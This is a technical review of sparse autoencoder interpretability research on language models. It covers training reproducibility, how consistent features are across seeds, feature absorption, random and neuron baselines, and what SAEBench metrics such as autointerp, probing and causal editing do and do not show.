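The order of the data is often the hardest part to recover. The Hugging Face dataset *openwebtext-llama3*, from the user chanind, is a copy of OpenWebText already split into tokens. Its metadata lists the tokenizer, the source, a context size of 8,192 and the fact that the data was shuffled, but the "seed" field is null. Everyone who downloads this copy gets the same order, but they couldn't recreate it from the original dataset. Training software usually mixes the activations again in a buffer, so the final order also depends on the buffer's size and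 seed.

Readers also need the code to know what a seed controls. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, every run used the same activations in the same order, and only the SAE's initial weights changed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed determined both the initial weights and the text samples.

Default settings change between software versions. Version 6 of SAELens raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. The bandwidth affects how the thresholds learn. A training script that relies on these defaults will train a different SAE after the update. Version 6 also removed ghost gradients and always starts the decoder bias at zero. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs used ghost gradients and started the bias at the geometric median of the activations, so repeating that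 recipe in version 6 requires changing the code.

### Configuration files and experiment trackers

SAELens now divides its training configuration into three parts. The main part covers the whole run, including the model, hook name, dataset, number of tokens, learning rate, context size and seed. A nested section called "sae" holds the input size, width, scaling method and sparsity settings, and another called "logger" controls what the software records. SAEs on Hugging Face come with a cfg.json file. According to SAELens' documentation, this file contains all the training settings, but some files from version 3 have the dataset, context size and L1 penalty but no learning rate, token count or seed.

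An experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases records what happened during a run, whereas a configuration file describes only the plan. SAELens can send the tracker the sparsity, mean squared error, explained variance and number of dead latents throughout training. In the documentation's example, a run of 30,000 steps logs these figures every 30 steps (1,000 records) and does a fuller evaluation every 600 steps (50 records). The tracker can also store checkpoints, which are copies of the SAE from partway through training. The example sets the number of checkpoints to zero, so anyone who copies it will have the training curves but no earlier versions of the SAE to examine.

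### What training curves add

The curves can show that a run stopped too early. The GPT-2 card that gives only "Layer: 7" reports an L0 of 4,412 after 1 million training tokens, so 72% of the SAE's 6,144 latents fire on a typical token. If L0 was still falling quickly at the end, longer training might fix the problem, but if it had levelled off, the sparsity penalty was probably too weak. The card has no curve, so readers can't tell which happened. SAELens' documentation describes a similar problem with the original JumpReLU loss, which works best with at least 2 billion tokens. If L0 isn't decreasing by the end, the documentation recommends a larger bandwidth.

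Curves also show when latents die and how the software revives them. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom describes earlier runs that periodically reinitialised dead latents. Each time, the loss jumped and took a while to settle. If a run ended soon after a jump, its final figures would be unusually bad, and only the curve would show why. In some of Bloom's earlier runs, latents that fired very often and seemed uninterpretable had instead produced "deceptively good looking statistics". Bloom therefore considers the histogram of firing frequencies one of the most important things to check, even though L0 is a fairly good guide to interpretability.

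Reconstruction can level off long before an SAE's latents settle, so someone who judges training by reconstruction alone could stop too early. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, then checked how many latents in the smaller runs closely matched one in the largest run. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. But for BatchTopK SAEs on the same model, the share of closely matched latents was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million.

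Independent runs might agree even less than this, because the two SAEs seem to have started from the same initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely if the initial weights were different.

### The limits of logs

Training logs are usually hosted on a separate service from the weights. If the owner deletes the logging project or makes it private, the link on the model card stops working while the SAE remains available. Copying the main curves into the repository with the weights would preserve them.

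A log also covers only the runs its owner chose to share. Developers often try many settings and release the best result, so its figures look slightly better than the recipe usually produces. For example, suppose ten runs differ only by chance and their explained variance has a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will be about 0.015 above the average. Someone who repeats the recipe once should expect the average. Without a record of the other nine runs, they may wrongly conclude that they made a mistake.

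Logs can't guarantee that the code did what its author intended, either, as the faulty ghost gradients in Bloom's runs show.

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Even a complete record only lets someone repeat the same run, and can't show whether another seed would have produced the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. Both were trained on an MLP in the small language model Pythia 160M, had 32,768 latents, and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

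Latents come in no particular order, so latent 5 in one SAE might correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

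By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of latents with a match rose only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. A researcher with only the other SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no such feature.

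SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents when they were wider or had a higher k. Longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs did.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* has a larger comparison on GPT-2. Its main experiment used 96 seeds of a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, using only decoder directions and the same cutoff of 0.7. The results for other SAE types show a trade-off with reconstruction:

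| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Latents matched in at least 95% of runs | Latents matched in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The last two SAEs explain the same share of the variance, but the TopK SAE has three times as many latents that almost never reappear. A user could not detect this difference from explained variance and L0.

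More training doesn't seem to make every latent reproducible. In the main TopK setup, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if the objective has only one best solution and training finds it. The plateau suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

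### An average instead of a cutoff

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent an SAE's latents are between runs, and propose a measure called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient). For two SAEs with M latents each and decoder directions a_i and b_j, it is:

PW-MCC = (1/M) max Σ |cos(a_i, b_j)|

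The sum is over matched pairs, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. A value of 1 means the two sets of directions are identical except for order and sign. Ignoring sign is questionable for SAEs, because two latents that point in opposite directions have different functions.

On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because PW-MCC averages similarity across matched pairs, while the 42% is the share of latents that pass a similarity cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, no latents would pass if every pair had a similarity of 0.69, but 70% would pass if 70% of pairs were identical and the rest unrelated, even though PW-MCC would be almost the same (0.69 and 0.70). The SAEs in the two studies also had different widths and hook points, and Song and colleagues picked the settings with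 the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is close to the best they could achieve.

The two papers also disagree about which architecture is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, and they attribute the lower ReLU score partly to the many rarely active ReLU latents, which had few good matches. Settings may matter as much as architecture here.

Song and colleagues cite a theorem under which TopK SAEs should learn the same latents in every training run. But the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. It also requires a suitable set of examples, which contains about 940,000 examples for 16 latents and k = 3. Their experiment with the same settings used only 50,000 examples and still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, so the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary.

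### Evidence for a common set of features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that SAEs find stable features. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, with only a few active at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, even an SAE too small to learn every feature will learn the most common ones. Wider SAEs should then keep those features and add rarer ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.

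Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five wider SAEs, again with a cutoff of 0.7. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different datasets, and any two of these shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The directions found by principal component analysis had a median overlap of 1% between datasets and never more than 15%, so it is less likely that the SAEs agreed merely because the datasets were similar.

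The 70% figure covers only roughly 2,900 latents, and their matches make up about 2% of the widest SAE. The other 98% could vary a great deal between runs without contradicting the result. The theorem also guarantees little for rare features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width, although simulations recovered many more. Most released SAEs are trained on the residual streams of language models, which Peng and colleagues leave for future work.

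### Matching rules and firing frequency

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a match. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. The encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% of latents also had similarities above 0.7. Either number could be reported as the share of latents the two SAEs have in common.

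A cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 isn't very strict. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two directions, so roughly half of a latent's squared length can be orthogonal to its match. The pairing method seems to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found almost the same matches whether each latent had to have a unique partner or could take the most similar one.

Firing frequency also explains part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times. Peng and colleagues also found that common latents were more likely to persist. A wider SAE has more rare latents, so its overall match rate can be lower even if its common latents are as stable as those in a narrower SAE. But frequency is only a rough guide, because Paulo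 and Belrose found quite a few unmatched latents that fired often.

When a latent doesn't reappear in a second run, the new SAE may still capture the information it carried. On GPT-2, the unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed. The same happened in a test with artificial data, where 80 features had distinct directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many pairs of directions can describe a plane equally well, and each run may learn a different pair. The unstable latents on GPT-2 also mattered less individually. Removing four times as many of them, to make up for their lower firing frequency, still damaged reconstruction and predictions less than removing stable ones.

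Most users can't check whether a second run finds the same features as the SAE they downloaded, because they would need another SAE trained with a different seed. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite used the same seed. McDougall and colleagues include extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2, but only at four selected layers of each model and for one combination of width and L0. Comparing a base-model SAE with its chat version is no substitute for comparing seeds, because the chat SAEs started from the base SAEs' weights.

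## Do good reconstruction and sparsity figures show that the features are real?

Good reconstruction and sparsity figures don't show on their own that the features are real. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with few latents and still learn directions that don't match the language model's features. This kind of mismatch happens often on artificial data, where researchers know the true features.

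### Why sparsity might lead to the right features

A serious argument for trusting sparse reconstruction assumes that a language model builds every activation from a few of a fixed set of feature directions. Other directions could describe the same activations, but it would usually take more of them. In an analogy from Peng and colleagues, someone who always sees a tree by a sidewalk could save a word by calling the scene a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one.

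Peng and colleagues prove that if a model has M features and uses at most K of them on any input, no other set of directions, however large, can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K at a time. A set of fewer than M directions needs at least 2K at once for some activations. The model's own features are the only set of exactly M directions that can describe every activation exactly with at most K at a time.

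The proof assumes that the inputs cover every combination of K features in enough variety, and that the feature directions are distinct enough that small groups of them can't nearly cancel out. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. Peng and colleagues' result that imperfect SAEs recover the most common features still assumes a suitable K. Nobody knows K for a real language model, and too low an L0 can itself make latents mix features.

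Real text doesn't contain every combination of features. The word "short" always starts with S, for example, so a feature for "short" never occurs without a feature for words that start with S.

### How absorption improves the figures

Suppose the feature "starts with S" is present on 100 tokens and the feature "short" on 10 of them. An SAE with one correct latent for each feature has 110 non-zero values over the 100 tokens, so its L0 is 1.1. If the "short" latent's decoder direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can be zero on those 10 tokens without changing any reconstruction. Explained variance and delta loss then stay the same and L0 falls to 1.0, even though the "starts with S" latent now misses 10% of the tokens where its feature is present.

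An L1 penalty also favours absorption. If the two features each have a strength of 1 and lie at right angles, the correct latents' values add up to 2 on "short", while a single latent pointing in the combined direction needs a value of only 1.41. In a TopK SAE, L0 can't fall because k is fixed, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can raise explained variance.

Someone who reads examples where the general latent fires won't notice the problem, because they all start with S. Only a search for words starting with S where the latent doesn't fire would reveal it.

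In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first produced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as in the example above.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by testing whether latents track a word's first letter, which is easy to check. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (how often it is right when it fires) and recall (the share of S words it fires on), was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word, and latent 1085 fired instead.

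Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero weakened the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that most people would label simply "short".

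Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, though they tried only a few that didn't use JumpReLU. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Choosing an SAE by its published figures can therefore favor one with more absorption, since extra width tends to raise explained variance and extra sparsity lowers L0.

The measure probably underestimates absorption. It counts a case only if the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. But first letters may be an unusually severe test, because every word has a first letter, and thousands of word-specific latents could absorb that information.

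Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width. Their theory predicts that general features lost as an SAE grows should return once it is large enough to represent both general and specific features. They tested this on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was best in one of the two widest SAEs, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of a general feature fell and then rose again as width increased. However, they used embedding models and chose the sparsity to suit their theory, so it's unclear whether the same would happen in the Gemma Scope SAEs, where increasing the width from 16,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse.

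### Counting recovered features on artificial data

Artificial data lets researchers count how many of the true features an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE with settings matched to the data. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features despite explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

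The features in this test occurred independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder, which is plausible. But TopK lost its advantage on real activations, and they conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data. The other three types' very low scores could be partly an artefact of that data too.

SynthSAEBench is more realistic. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when the more general feature above it does. Other features are correlated, and some are far more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on it and found that explained variance was a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution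 before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction but poor latents.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1.

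Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on this benchmark and got nearly the opposite result. The types with higher explained variance generally matched the true directions better. At k = 100, TopK had an explained variance of 0.95 and an average similarity of 0.83, while Matryoshka came last on both, with 0.84 and 0.38. The two teams' tests therefore disagree on whether explained variance is a good way to rank SAEs. Even in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, high explained variance did not guarantee a close match to the true directions, since BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.49.

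A latent whose direction matches a feature may still not be useful, because the encoder determines when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK latent can have the right decoder direction but almost never fire for its feature, because other latents have higher scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also measured each latent's F1 score against its closest feature. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

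An F1 of 0.88 and a recovery rate of 9% measure different things. F1 is an average over the latents an SAE has, while the recovery rate also counts the features it missed. The SynthSAEBench SAEs had 4,096 latents, so even perfect ones could have represented only a quarter of the features individually. The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see SynthSAEBench as a minimum test. When an SAE fails on a real language model, one possible explanation is that the model's features aren't single directions. In SynthSAEBench every feature is a single direction, and the SAEs still make mistakes. But the benchmark can't measure how common those mistakes are in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation and overlap to simulate, and that real networks may contain structure nobody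 has thought to include.

### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues tried a different test. They prevented parts of an SAE from learning and checked how much its scores suffered. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values. Training can only change when each latent fires and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
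- **Frozen encoder:** Random encoder directions determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

The main results seem damning. The baselines reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B make clear:

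| SAE, L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which explained only 57% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues drew that decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they already tended towards the directions in which activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance was 43%.

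The scores also need to be compared with what a useless SAE would get. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. In the causal editing test, researchers change latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at both, so an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B had an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

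On that model, then, causal editing scores hardly differed between a working SAE and a broken one. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the do-nothing level and the frozen decoder 0.05. Probing gaps can also be larger than they look. With five latents, the frozen decoder got about 20% of answers wrong and the trained SAE 15%, which is a third more errors for the frozen decoder.

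Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good. Training clearly has an effect, but the gap in the usual scores between an SAE that learned its directions and one that didn't is smaller than one would hope.

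### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline overall and also the least random. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises their similarity from about 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10^315 that any soft-frozen direction could point exactly along a given feature. That is a good reason to doubt that these latents match features closely, but they can still be much closer to features than random directions are.

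Smaller movements also improved reconstruction substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, directions could turn by only 18 degrees. Explained variance was still 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions. The causal editing score was 0.68, compared with 0.56, but probing didn't improve. With 160 latents active at once, many small learned changes can add up.

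Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also achieve most of their reconstruction with nearly random directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), although most of its directions had hardly moved. After 10%, similarities to the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. But these early measurements don't show where the directions end up. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between decoders from different seeds kept rising for over 1,000 epochs.

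Comparing runs with different seeds might distinguish trained SAEs from these baselines better than the benchmark scores do. Two fully frozen decoders with different seeds would share almost no directions. Even if two soft-frozen latents turned as far as possible towards the same feature, their similarity would typically be only about 0.36. Trained SAEs with different seeds have shared 42% of their latents at a similarity cutoff of 0.7, which would be very hard to explain if their directions had stayed close to random.

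I therefore think the soft-frozen results are good evidence against relying on the metrics, but weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### The proposed minimum check

Korznikov and colleagues recommend a protocol for anyone who uses benchmark scores to argue that a new type of SAE learns meaningful features. Developers train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, then run the same evaluations on the baselines and the new SAE. They use several seeds where possible and report the gap between the new SAE and the baselines on each metric instead of a single pass or fail.

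Each SAE in the paper took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens using one A100 GPU, so three baselines would add about 36 GPU-hours. That is practical for one SAE, but for a large suite, developers would have to limit the baselines to a few representative layers.

A small gap can also mean that the benchmark is weak. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that SAEBench's metrics have problems with noise and with telling better SAEs from worse ones. But probing can reveal large differences that reconstruction misses. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, a standard BatchTopK SAE and two variants with a different encoder had practically the same reconstruction quality, yet single-latent probing accuracy was 0.67 for the standard SAE and about 0.81 for the variants.

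### SAEs trained on random language models

Another check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token had a different input vector each time.

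In many settings, SAEs had similar explained variance and autointerp scores on trained and random models, while the control's autointerp scores were close to chance. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

A random model can preserve structure from its input. If an input x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active. An SAE could correctly recover those entries, which reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks may make activations sparser, but they didn't settle which of the two effects explains their results.

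Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the latents of trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents. The spread was generally lower in random models, where latents tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens.

This supports a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. A description such as "fires on the word 'file'" is easy to test, so single-token latents get high autointerp scores whether or not the model has learned anything. Bricken and colleagues tried a random one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token latents and couldn't make much sense of the rest, but autointerp distinguished the random model from the trained one. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer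 gap between random and trained models at their smallest model sizes.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't establish that SAEs learn anything extra from trained models, though they don't rule it out. They recommend random-model baselines along with measures of how abstract the latents are. Their results cover one family of models and one training dataset.

### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

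SAEs also need to be compared with the model's own neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but two recent works from Goodfire challenge that view.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents described the neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Passages written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

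Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main job, often with related offshoots. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what counts as one job.

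If this holds up, researchers should compare an SAE for an MLP with that MLP's neurons, using the same descriptions, test passages and number of active units. The neurons need no extra training, and using all of them gives no reconstruction error, so the SAE's error would be justified only if its features were easier to interpret or more useful.

The published numbers aren't enough to settle that comparison. The 95% accuracy isn't comparable with the 90% autointerp score for Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, because the models, descriptions and tests all differ. Random text is also an easy contrast, and the neuron descriptions work best for strong activations. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons to serve as a direct baseline.

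## Do better figures make a sparse autoencoder more useful?

Better figures often don't make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more useful. Some SAEs with slightly worse reconstruction are much better at keeping concepts separate, and SAEs whose latents are easier to describe are only a little better for steering. When researchers can already define the concept they want to detect, simple classifiers usually do at least as well as SAEs.

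### How SAEBench scores an SAE

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0s from about 20 to 1,000. The researchers trained them all on the same text in the same order, which makes the scores easier to compare.

The eight metrics include loss recovered and absorption. The absorption score also counts the partial and shared cases that the original measure did not count.

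For an autointerp score, a language model (GPT-4o mini in SAEBench) reads passages that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. It then gets 14 unmarked passages in random order, ten chosen at random and four that activate the latent. Using only the description, the model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of passages it classifies correctly. A model that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 (10/14), so an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 covers about a third of the range between that baseline and a perfect score.

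Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text. For each task, the software finds the latent whose average activity differs most between the two classes and trains a simple classifier on it. Other versions use the top two or five latents. The score is accuracy on held-out examples.

RAVEL is the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used on their partly random SAEs. For example, the evaluator tries to make the language model place Paris in Japan by copying some of the latent values for "Tokyo" onto the token "Paris". A trained mask selects which latents to copy. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, a useful reference point for SAEs.

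Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, every professor in the training data is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The evaluator sets the latents most relevant to gender to zero, then tests the classifier on male and female members of both professions:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

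A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracy before and after this change, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and the ideal classifier reaches 95%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The evaluator might train a classifier for each of five professions, then zero the latents most relevant to one profession. The score is the fall in that profession's classifier accuracy minus the average fall for the others. If the accountant classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3, the score is 0.17.

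The unlearning test measures how well an SAE can suppress dangerous biological knowledge. The evaluator selects latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. The evaluator tries several settings and keeps only those that preserve over 99% accuracy on unrelated questions. The SAE's result is the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology among those settings.

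Running all eight evaluations on an SAE with 16,000 latents took about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup. The time required is therefore not a strong reason to leave such scores out of a small release.

### Slightly worse reconstruction, much better separation

Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench to compare Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Both had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

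| SAE type | Explained variance | Absorption score (lower is better) | Latents per first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72% | 0.49 | 3 |
| Matryoshka | 70% | 0.05 | 1 |

The last column is the average number of latents that together detect a word's first letter. At larger L0s, the two types did about equally well when their reconstructions replaced the original activations, despite the Matryoshka SAEs' lower explained variance.

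Karvonen and colleagues found that at L0s of about 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But at L0s below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven SAE types for reconstruction.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs was clearest at 65,000 latents and could shrink or disappear at smaller widths, according to the March 2025 update by Karvonen and colleagues. Above an L0 of 200, they often did no better than other types. Their lead on SCR also didn't appear on Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small language model represents concepts like professions less clearly.

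As other SAE types widened from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their scores for loss recovered and autointerp generally rose, but absorption got worse and most types did worse on SCR. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents showed the same pattern.

Explained variance can still reveal a poor SAE. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered and also did worse than every other type on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But SAEBench often couldn't distinguish between the newer types introduced mainly to improve reconstruction. A gain of one or two percentage points in explained variance is therefore little reason to expect a more useful SAE. Lower explained variance isn't a sign of quality either. Matryoshka training adds a constraint that improves separation but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

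Failed training can even improve an absorption score. In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any type. They think the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia 1B with SAEs trained on a version with random weights. The trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on autointerp. Some of the difference comes from the language models themselves, since probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

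### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. The SAEs had about 16,000 latents each and covered five SAE types and six L0s from about 50 to 820. Wang and colleagues then compared each SAE's autointerp score with how well its latents steered the model.

For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents, one at a time, while the model followed ordinary instructions. Another language model rated from 0 to 2 how well each response expressed the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They used five instructions to choose the steering strength and another five to measure the score.

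The rank correlation between autointerp and steering scores (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the higher autointerp score in a pair also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

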